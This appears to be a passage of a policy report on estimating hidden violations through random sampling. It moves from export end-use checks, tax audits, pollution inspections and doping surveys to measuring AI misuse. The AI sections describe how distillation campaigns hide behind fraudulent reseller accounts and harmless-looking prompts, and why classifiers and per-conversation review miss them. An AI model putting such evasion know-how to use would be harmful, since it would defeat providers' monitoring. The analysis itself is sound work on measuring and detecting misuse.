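Suppose officials check n randomly chosen shipments and find no diversion. If a fraction P of all shipments is diverted and the checks never miss a diversion, the probability of this result is (1 − P)ⁿ. When P is 1 percent, that probability falls to 5 percent at n = 299. So after about 300 checks without a diversion, officials can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than roughly 1 percent of shipments are diverted.

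If the checks sometimes miss, P in the formula becomes P multiplied by the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 50 percent, officials need about 600 clean checks to reach the same conclusion. The table shows how many they need in other cases:

| To show that prevalence is below | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 9,985 |

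These numbers hardly depend on how many shipments are on the list. Three hundred checks are about as informative for 2 million shipments as for 20,000, so a low coverage rate does not by itself prevent a good estimate. But a prevalence just under 1 percent would mean nearly 200 diversions among 20,000 shipments and nearly 20,000 among 2 million.

Officials would probably find some diversions. Three in 300 checks would give an estimated diversion rate of 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.9 percent. Refusals could add more uncertainty than sampling error. If 15 of the 300 companies refused a visit and the rest passed, as much as 5 percent of the sample could have been diverted.

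BIS completed 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, so 300 random ones would take up about a sixth of its capacity.

### Weighting the results

Officials can combine checks on shipments that had different chances of selection by giving each shipment a weight of 1 divided by its chance. A shipment with a 1 in 50 chance of selection stands for 50 shipments, including itself. To estimate the total number of diversions, officials add up the weights of the diverted shipments they found. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

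Suppose specialists mark 500 of 10,000 shipments as suspicious. Officials check 100 of the 500 at random and find that 20 were diverted. They also check 190 of the other 9,500 at random and find two diversions. They checked one in five of the suspicious shipments and one in 50 of the others, so the estimate is 20 × 5 + 2 × 50 = 200 diversions, or 2 percent of all shipments. The unweighted rate, 22 out of 290, is 7.6 percent.

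Most of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary shipments. If officials had found one fewer diversion among the suspicious shipments, the estimate would have fallen from 200 to 195. One fewer among the ordinary shipments would have lowered it to 150.

Specialists could keep choosing targets by judgment. A shipment they are certain to check has a selection chance of 1, so it represents only itself. Officials could then check a random sample of all the shipments the specialists passed over, which would directly measure p₀, the prevalence among shipments without a targeted check. It would no longer matter that specialists keep no record of how they choose.

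In the earlier example of 50,000 sensitive shipments and 676 targeted checks, as many as 33 percent of shipments could have been diverted, even assuming that targeting did no worse than chance. Suppose officials also checked 300 of the remaining 49,324 shipments at random and found three diversions. If those checks caught every diversion, the share diverted would be around 1 percent and very likely below 3 percent. If they caught only 30 percent of diversions, the upper limit would be about 10 percent. This range is still wide, but its upper limit no longer depends on an assumption about how well specialists choose which shipments to check.

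### Random tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has combined targeted and random audits for decades. Its ordinary audits target returns that look wrong. To estimate how much tax people fail to pay, its National Research Program groups individual returns by characteristics such as income and self-employment, then audits a random sample from each group.

These audits have shown the IRS which income taxpayers misreport most. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), they misreport about 1 percent of income when someone else, such as an employer, also reports most of it to the IRS, and about 55 percent when there is little or no such reporting. The IRS also uses the audit results to update the models that select returns for targeted audits. Random end-use checks could similarly show BIS which of its warning signs predict diversion.

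Random selection does not reveal violations that the examiner misses. The random audits for tax years 2014 to 2016 found $145 billion a year in tax that individuals owed on underreported income. The IRS raised this to $278 billion using detection-controlled estimation, Feinstein's method of comparing examiners. Nearly half of the final estimate is therefore tax that no examiner found. IRS officials told GAO they did not know whether the correction was too large or too small. It would be too small if every examiner missed the same kinds of evasion, and too large if some examiners wrongly reported violations. Officials can't easily test it because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

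The program has also become much smaller. The IRS audited about 45,000 randomly chosen returns for tax year 2001, about 14,000 for 2015 and only 4,000 for 2018. It attributes the reduction to declining resources. For 2019 it tried a new design that uses machine learning to score returns for risk. For 2021 it used only this design, with 1,500 returns drawn at random from the whole population and 2,500 chosen because they seemed likely to owe much more tax. Because the small random sample leaves more uncertainty, the IRS is looking for ways to add its ordinary audits to the estimate.

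GAO found that the technical documents for the new design were not detailed enough for an analyst to rerun the selection models independently. This matters because the weights can only be as accurate as the record of how each return was selected. BIS specialists often leave shipping documents out of the case file, so the agency would have to keep much more careful records to use a similar design.

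Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) describes the selected taxpayers as "guinea pigs" who often pay for professional help and spend considerable time collecting documents. It proposes compensating those whose tax does not change, unless they committed fraud.

### Catching evasion and measuring it with the same audits

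*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much there was. The team, which included IRS researchers, used the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014. Because the IRS had audited every return in the data, the team could compare each estimate with the result for the whole group.

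In each simulated year, a computer program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit and received the results a year later. One version always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Another, called adaptive bin sampling, sorted returns into groups by predicted risk, gave the riskier groups a higher chance of selection, and chose at random within each group. Every return had a known chance of selection, so the program could weight the results.

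The researchers ran each method on 20 subsets of the data. In the table, bias is how far the average estimate was from the true figure, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates. Both are percentages of the true figure.

| How the program chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits finding little or nothing | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
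| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest, some at random | $41.3 million | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 38% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Adaptive bin sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection and had almost no bias. It found about 7 percent less than always choosing the riskiest returns.

However, estimates from adaptive bin sampling varied so much that a single one could easily be further from the truth than a biased estimate. The typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 25 percent for adaptive bin sampling, 19 percent for choosing only the riskiest returns, and 10 percent for the simple mixture. The mixture did best because it estimated the total with a statistical model of all returns instead of weighting the audited ones. But Henderson and colleagues consider such models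 unacceptable for many public purposes, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small.

The case for weighting is stronger for end-use checks than these errors suggest. The tax model used 500 pieces of information about each return and was trained on thousands of random audits. BIS has no comparable data, so it would have little reason to trust a model's estimate of diversion among unchecked shipments.

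### Re-checking polluting factories

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much repeat checks can reveal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20 percent of these auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

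To learn what happened under the old rules, engineers also visited some of the other factories unannounced. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Even if the auditors were right about every factory in their 7 percent, they reported only about 12 percent of the violators. In addition, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Emissions can change between visits, but that would not explain this difference.

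Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the repeat visits. The design would transfer well to end-use checks, but the 12 percent figure would not, because export control officers are not hired or paid by the companies they visit.

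Suppose officials make 300 random end-use checks, find six diversions and rate the other 294 checks favorable. A second team re-checks 60 of the favorable ones, chosen at random, and finds two more diversions. Each re-check represents 4.9 favorable checks, so the first team missed an estimated ten diversions. That raises the estimated prevalence from 2 percent to about 5 percent (16 in 300) and puts the first team's sensitivity, the share of diversions it caught, at about 38 percent. The prevalence estimate is rough because it rests on only two discoveries, and it is too low if the second team also missed some diversions.

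### Random inspections as a deterrent

A second experiment in Gujarat gives a reason to keep some targeting. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for a group of factories, assigning the extra inspections at random. Compliance improved only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose.

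The regulator had been targeting its inspections heavily. Half of the factories received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about pollution.

The main argument for random end-use checks is that they would measure diversion, and BIS should not expect them to prevent much of it. The Gujarat regulator, which inspects nearby factories every year, may know far more about them than a specialist in the United States knows about a distributor abroad. If BIS's targeting is worse than the Gujarat regulator's, BIS would lose less by adding random checks.

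### Anonymous surveys of athletes

In sport, researchers have compared official test results with anonymous surveys. At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar, they asked athletes about doping in a way that hid individual answers.

*Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) explains how one of the two methods worked. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" answered. But about a third of athletes should get the birthday question, and half of those should say yes, which accounts for about 17 percent of all athletes. If 46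 percent of all athletes say yes, the other 29 percentage points come from the two-thirds who got the doping question, so about 44 percent of that group admitted doping.

In the other method, athletes saw four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many of the five were true. The birthday statements should average two true answers per athlete, so anything above two would indicate doping. In fact the averages were below two, which implied a negative number of dopers. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, therefore used a model in which some athletes ignored the instructions and gave a low number. The review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* gives the share of positive official tests at the same events:

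| Event | Positive tests | Birthday-or-doping question | Count of true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Championships | 0.5% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| Pan-Arab Games | 3.6% | 57.1% | 10.6% |

Both surveys' estimates of doping are well above the rate of positive tests, although a test covers a shorter period than the 12 months in the survey question. But the estimates differ by a factor of two at one event and five at the other, and they rank the two events in opposite order.

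The best evidence about which figures to believe comes from a question with a roughly known answer. At the Pan-Arab Games, the counting method also put the share of athletes using dietary supplements at 8.6 percent. Ulrich and colleagues point out that other studies find about 70 percent, and that the birthday-or-doping question did too. They show that if athletes lost count of some true statements, the same data would fit doping rates of 37 and 40 percent. This is a strong reason to distrust the lower figures, but it does not establish the higher ones, since people may answer differently about supplements than about breaking the rules.

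A more conventional survey also found more doping than official results suggest. In 2020, Davoren, Rulison and colleagues asked American athletes directly but anonymously about doping (*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, 2024). Of 1,398 respondents, between 6.5 and 9.2 percent reported using something prohibited in the past year, most often cannabis during competition. In 2021, officials sanctioned about 1 percent of the American athletes they tested.

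The supplement question is a more useful model than a survey about smuggling, which foreign distributors would have little reason to trust, however well it hid their answers. Officials could test end-use checks on cases with a known answer. They would send officers to companies that investigators already know have resold their goods, without telling the officers which companies those are. The share of these companies that the officers caught would directly estimate sensitivity, at least for the kinds of diversion that investigators can discover.

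### The dispute over how many checks are enough

In its May 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS assess how many high-risk shipments it should check to "effectively mitigate potential compliance risk". BIS refused, arguing that the number depends on the administration's changing priorities and on where BIS officers can get access. It also warned that an arbitrary target would encourage staff to rush through checks to meet it.

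The inspector general called this reply nonresponsive and asked BIS to reconsider. The auditors agreed that priorities and access matter, but noted that BIS already sets targets for the number of checks in its annual performance plan. If targets lead to hasty checks, the existing ones would already have that effect.

BIS reasonably worries that rushed checks will miss diversions. If rushing cuts the share of diversions that checks detect from 100 to 50 percent, 600 hurried checks that find nothing provide no more evidence than 300 careful ones. The loss would be hard to see, because a missed diversion would get a favorable rating. This is a reason to re-check some favorable ratings, but not to avoid working out how many checks BIS needs.

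The recommendation does not define how much risk would remain after a "sufficient" number of checks. How many checks are sufficient depends on their purpose. Suppose buyers divert 100 of 1,000 high-risk shipments. Perfect checks of 300 shipments chosen at random would probably give an estimated diversion rate between 7 and 13 percent, which is accurate enough for most policy decisions. But they would find only about 30 of the diversions. To find half, officials would have to check 500 shipments or choose them better than at random. The number needed to deter smugglers is harder to calculate because it depends on how smugglers respond to the risk of a visit.

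BIS could therefore work out with a short calculation how many checks it needs to measure diversion, even if it can't say how many would reduce diversion to an acceptable level. The inspector general did not ask for random checks, but without some, BIS will find it hard to tell whether any number of checks is enough.

### What random checks would cost

Each random check uses time that an officer could have spent on a suspicious company. Suppose BIS makes 1,840 checks a year and finds diversion in 7 percent of targeted checks and 1 percent of random ones. If all the checks are targeted, it finds about 129 diversions. If a tenth are random, it finds about 118. The loss of 11 would be smaller if BIS gave up its least promising targets first. If BIS found diversion as often in random checks as in targeted ones, it would lose nothing and would learn that its targeting does not work.

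Travel could be a bigger expense. A random draw will select some shipments in countries without an export control officer, and BIS can't drop them without leaving those countries out of the estimate. BIS could save money by choosing a few cities at random and then several shipments in each. It would still know each shipment's chance of selection, but the estimate would be less precise if companies in the same city tend to behave alike.

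Officials would still need consent for a random visit and would usually have to announce it. But they could truthfully tell a company that its selection implied no suspicion, a small advantage that might make some honest companies more willing to cooperate.

The State Department would also have to fit random checks into a law that ties Blue Lantern to high-risk exports. It could probably define a high-risk group first and then pick exports to check at random from within it. An estimate of diversion would also be most useful for that group.

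### Inspecting exported AI chips at random

For AI chips, it would be better to sample individual chips at random than companies. In the earlier example, 99 companies each keep 1,000 chips and one company resells 99,000. A random draw of one company has a 1 percent chance of picking the reseller, while a random draw of one chip has a 50 percent chance of picking one the reseller bought.

Officials would need a list of the serial numbers of exported chips and the companies that are supposed to have them. If smugglers had diverted 3 percent of the chips on the list, a random draw of 100 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip. Officials might need far fewer than 100 visits, because large data centers would hold many of the selected chips.

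Inspectors should not reveal the serial numbers of the chips they plan to check until they arrive. A company that knew the numbers in advance would need to bring back only those chips. If a data center has secretly resold half of its chips and inspectors ask to see ten chosen at random, the chance that all ten are there is about 1 in 1,000. The check would work even if the company had weeks to prepare for the visit, unless it could recover or convincingly imitate most of the missing chips.

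A missing chip would not always have been smuggled, since the owner may have returned it for repair or sold it legally. Inspectors would also have to open servers that are running customers' work, so some honest data centers would object.

Random visits could also complement the location software that Grunewald and Fist propose, since a smuggler might fake its reports. Officials could give chips that fail to report a high chance of a visit and the rest a small one, then weight the results to account for the difference. If inspectors could not find some of the chips that had reported a permitted location, officials would know that the software was missing diversions and could estimate how many.

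## Sampling how AI systems are used

A company that runs an AI model over the internet is much better placed than an export control officer to learn what its customers do. Every request passes through the company's computers, which usually keep a record of it for a while. The company can randomly sample a million conversations without paying for travel, getting a foreign ministry's consent or warning users, and users who hear about the sample later can't change what they typed.

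The question is much the same as for exports, namely how much misuse there is, including misuse that nobody noticed. The two fields overlapped in June 2026, when, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026), the Trump administration banned all non-US users from the most advanced models of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. To enforce a rule like that, a company has to know who is really behind each account.

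### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

A provider sampling its own service can avoid much of what makes the unfavorable rate hard to interpret. It can select conversations at random with almost no effort, so it doesn't have to guess how the suspicious ones differ from the rest, and users can't refuse a check. Several reviewers can also judge the same transcript independently, because reading it doesn't change it. Their disagreements would provide some evidence of how often reviewers miss problems, which nobody has for end-use checks.

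Recognizing misuse is harder, though. An officer looking for a machine tool can match its serial number, but a thief may ask about a flaw in a company's software in the same words as the engineer who has to fix it. Some people are arguably both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into companies to extort them and claimed to have collected legitimate rewards from two of them for reporting security flaws. Warning signs may also be subtle or spread across many messages, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, notes about conversations that suggest a risk of violence or self-harm.

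It is also less clear what to count. A sample could count harmful requests, answers that provide what was asked for, or harm that someone then does with those answers. Transcripts record the requests and answers but seldom the harm. If a model gets better at refusing, harmful requests could stay level while harm falls, so a published rate is hard to use unless the publisher specifies which of the three it measures.

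Harmful AI use is probably much rarer than unfavorable end-use checks. The State Department rated 27 percent of its Blue Lantern cases unfavorable in fiscal 2025, while the kinds of conversation that worry AI companies often make up less than one in a thousand conversations. At such low rates, a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) can be right 99.9 percent of the time and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common harmful use is.

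### Bans and case reports

Counts of banned accounts are the AI companies' nearest equivalent to a count of unfavorable checks. Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it had banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The earlier rows of this table come from Anthropic's edition of February 2025 and Anthropic's edition of August 2025:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
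|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, so the number rose almost eightfold in the next six months. Misuse may have risen much less. Anthropic does not publish the number of accounts it could have banned, and Claude may have had many more users in 2026. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting violations.

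The definition changed as well. In August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The 2026 page adds the company's terms of service and its policy on which countries it serves. The 2026 figure could therefore include someone who writes a wedding speech from an unsupported country. It could also count the same fraudster several thousand times, since opening a new account after a ban is easy.

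The appeals provide a little evidence about mistaken bans. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 11 percent of the appeals it received, up from 3 percent a year earlier. If 11 percent of all the bans were mistaken, that would be about 1.2 million accounts. But people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the share among all bans is probably lower, though some people with a good case surely gave up. The appeals provide no evidence about how many misusers kept their accounts.

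Companies also publish case reports about operations they have stopped. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. These reports are useful for learning how criminals and spies work with AI, but they aren't a representative sample. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

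How an investigation starts also affects what investigators find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) concerns scammers in Cambodia whom the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Scammers who never used WhatsApp would not have produced that lead. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented personas to encourage criticism of the United States. The people behind them also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. More careful operators would not tell a chatbot that, so they are presumably underrepresented in the case reports.

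Apart from one case of model copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic points to the stronger safeguards on those models, which is a plausible explanation, but the same pattern would appear if people who misuse the strongest models were harder to catch.

### Copying a model through fraudulent accounts

The nearest thing to diversion is unauthorized distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers, and companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of getting around this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic thus appeared to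 be selling to permitted customers when the service was going to companies its rules exclude.

In September, Anthropic disclosed more and larger campaigns, which it attributed to these companies among others:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | more than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | more than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | more than 12.1 million |
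| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | more than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | more than 400,000 |

In February, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, so the new figure for two weeks is 80 times as high. The copying may have grown that much, but Anthropic had also built better tools for detecting it. Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of exchanges, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them the 151 million represents.

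Resellers play the role that foreign distributors play in smuggling. According to Anthropic, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. In its September report, the company alleges that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Those customers believed they were using Kimi. Their requests appeared in Anthropic's records under 5,380 accounts, most of which seemed to be in Singapore or Japan. A random sample of Claude conversations would include some of these people, but an analyst who assumed the account holder was the user would get both the person and the country wrong.

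A random sample of exchanges could reveal copying that a sample of accounts would probably miss. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Suppose the provider had 50 million accounts and 200 million exchanges a day, both invented figures. The 3,500 accounts would be 0.007 percent of the total, and a random draw of 1,000 accounts would have about a 7 percent chance of including one. The 3 million exchanges would be 1.5 percent of the day's total, so a random draw of 1,000 exchanges would include about 15 of them.

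But a reviewer would probably pass all 15. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A review that covers one exchange at a time would detect almost none of this kind of misuse, however large the sample. The provider would have to draw exchanges at random and then investigate the whole account behind each one, along with any accounts that share its payment details or timing. Busy accounts would be more likely to be selected, but analysts could correct for this with weights.

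### Measurements on random samples

Several studies of randomly sampled conversations come closer to measuring prevalence. For an early one, *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built a system of the same name at Anthropic to summarize how people use Claude without anyone reading their conversations. An AI model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. In a random sample of a million conversations, the most common task was web and mobile app development, at just over 10 percent.

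Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, which is only good enough for common topics. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, much less than an end-use check. To protect privacy, Clio also discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, so ten people who each ask for help with a different crime would not appear in its results. It works better on coordinated misuse, which forms a group of its own, and it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines.

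OpenAI's large usage study is similar. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample was 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans, and the researchers read none of them. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* on the personal blog Thoughtful Technologist, the researchers tested the classifiers on only 149 conversations from a public collection, and the people who labeled these often disagreed.

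Modest errors don't matter much for a finding like that. If 70 percent of messages are unrelated to work and the classifier gets 5 percent of each type wrong, it would report 68 percent. But if the true share of a type of message is 0.01 percent, the same error rate would produce a reported share of about 5 percent, 500 times too high.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people. The shares of messages are lower, at 0.01 percent for psychosis or mania and 0.05 percent for suicidal thoughts, a broader category than suicidal planning.

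OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, and explains that detecting a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false positives. It does not give the sample size or its classifiers' error rates. Even a tiny error rate could greatly affect the figures on users. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, and a typical user sent 50 messages a week, it would wrongly flag about 0.05 percent of users every week.

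The most detailed recent study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,499,397 random conversations from one week of December 2025 for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. It rated 0.076 percent of conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In 0.048 percent, it found evidence that such a distortion had actually happened (95 percent confidence interval, 0.045 to 0.052 percent).

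Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so this rate does not measure malicious use. But their method could be used to measure misuse, and they reported unusually clearly how they tested it. A small, cheap model screened every conversation and passed 110,233 of them, or 7 percent, to a larger model, which rated them.

The narrow confidence interval covers only sampling error, which is tiny with 1.5 million conversations. Errors by the two models matter much more. In a test on conversations that users had given feedback on, the screening model dropped about 12 percent of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure. But the screening model passed 22 percent of the test conversations, three times the share it passed in the random sample, so the 12 percent figure may not hold for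 ordinary use.

To test the larger model, one person labeled 50 conversations on seven measures. The model's rating matched exactly 74 percent of the time and was within one step on a four-point scale 96 percent of the time. That is respectable, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure a small false-positive rate. Even if the model had made no false-positive errors in 50 harmless conversations, its true error rate could be as high as 6 percent. The severe rating for distorted beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the larger model wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 1,000 of the conversations it saw, about 110 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. At 1 in 100, nearly all of the 1,140 would be mistakes.

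Sharma and colleagues argue that if their classifier were prone to false positives when rating whether a distortion had actually happened, it would have produced many spurious detections. A classifier that flags 0.048 percent of conversations can indeed be wrong about no more than roughly 0.048 percent of the harmless ones, but every flag could still be wrong. The researchers also consider their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound, since people may never return to tell Claude that they regret its advice. The true rate may well be higher for that reason, but without a measured false-positive rate the published figure isn't a firm minimum.

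### Ten harmful conversations in a million

When misuse is rare, false alarms dominate the flagged conversations. Suppose 10 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier flags 80 percent of the harmful ones and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag 8 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the provider publishes the flagged share as its misuse rate, it will report about 0.1 percent, which is 100 times the true rate.

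The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for this and gives the right answer of 10 if the provider knows the exact error rates. But if the provider believes the false-alarm rate is 0.09 percent when it is really 0.1 percent, the formula gives 135 harmful conversations. If the provider believes it is 0.11 percent, the formula gives a negative number. Measuring a false-alarm rate that precisely would require reviewing an enormous number of conversations.

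Having people read the conversations the classifier flagged is much easier. We assume for now that these reviewers make no mistakes, need five minutes per conversation and cost $60 an hour. Reading all 1,008 flagged conversations then takes 84 hours and costs about $5,000. The reviewers find the 8 harmful ones, so the estimate drops from about 1,000 to 8.

That still leaves the 2 harmful conversations that the classifier missed. To estimate how many it missed, the reviewers have to read a random sample of the other 998,992. The table shows what they can conclude with 95 percent confidence if they find nothing harmful in that sample:

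| Unflagged conversations read | Total hours | Total cost | Harmful conversations in the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | $5,000 | 8 or more |
| 3,000 | 334 | $20,000 | 8 to about 1,000 |
| 259,000 | 21,700 | $1.3 million | 8 to 17 |

Reviewing flagged conversations is an efficient use of effort, but reviewing unflagged ones takes a lot of work and only slowly narrows the range of possible misuse rates. We would learn a lot about diversion from 300 random end-use checks if it affects a few percent of shipments. For misuse that affects one conversation in 100,000, a sample has to be about a thousand times larger to be as informative.

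A provider could lower the cost by having reviewers focus on conversations that the classifier almost flagged, then weighting the results to account for the uneven sampling. This works well if the classifier came close to flagging most of the misuse it missed. But misuse that looks entirely ordinary, such as distillation, would remain in the very large group of conversations that reviewers barely sample.

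It could also test the classifier on conversations already known to be harmful, such as those from past investigations. If the classifier flags 80 of 100 such conversations, its sensitivity is probably between 71 and 87 percent, and dividing the 8 confirmed cases by 80 percent gives an estimated total of about 10. This takes far less work than reading 259,000 conversations. But like end-use checks on known resellers, the test covers only the kinds of misuse that investigators can discover.

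Human reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirm just 1 percent of the 1,000 false alarms, they will report 18 harmful conversations instead of 8. Requiring two reviewers to agree would almost eliminate this error if they erred independently, but the same ambiguous sentence may mislead both. Even experts disagree about difficult conversations. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's responses about mental health were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

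A provider might use a stronger AI model in place of most human reviewers. At Clio's 2024 price, processing 259,000 conversations would cost about $126, though a careful review by a strong model would cost more. But the models could share blind spots, just as tax examiners with the same training may overlook the same kind of evasion, so people would still have to check a random sample of the model's decisions.

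### Use that the provider cannot see

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the files needed to run it. The developer then has no record of what people do with it. A sample of conversations on a company's website, however large, cannot represent that use, just as visits to Singapore cannot reveal what happened to goods that went to Dubai.

Even on its own service, a company lacks some records and may not be allowed to use others. Tamkin and colleagues left out all business customers, customers who build Claude into their own software, and customers whose contracts bar Anthropic from retaining their data. OpenAI's usage study covered only consumer plans. These exclusions are reasonable for studying how individuals use a chatbot, but they leave a serious gap for studying misuse, since an automated hacking operation is more likely to reach the model through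 its own software than through the ordinary chat page.

Misuse can also move between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so each company sees only part of it. According to Anthropic, researchers at Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. This would have lowered Fable's misuse rate and raised the other company's. Fable's safeguards succeeded, but adding up all the companies' rates would show much less improvement, or none.

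### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Sampling works poorly for behavior so rare that even a large sample contains no example. But AI developers, unlike export officials, can send the same request to a model thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used repeated requests to predict dangerous answers before any had appeared in testing.

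The first step is to measure, for each test request, the probability that the model gives a dangerous answer. This is more informative than recording whether a single answer was dangerous. If 1,000 requests each produce a safe answer, a developer knows only that the average risk is probably below 0.3 percent. Measuring the probabilities could also show how close the model came to failing, for example that one of those requests had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer.

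The risk of the worst request grows as people send more requests, and Jones and colleagues found that this growth is often regular. If p is the probability for the riskiest 1 in n requests, −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests has a one in a million chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the straight line holds, it shrinks by another third each time n grows tenfold. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 would have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 requests and seen nothing go wrong would have good reason to expect trouble at 100,000.

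Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests was too low 72 percent of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, their method came within a factor of ten in 86 percent of the misuse cases. The average error across all the settings was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more.

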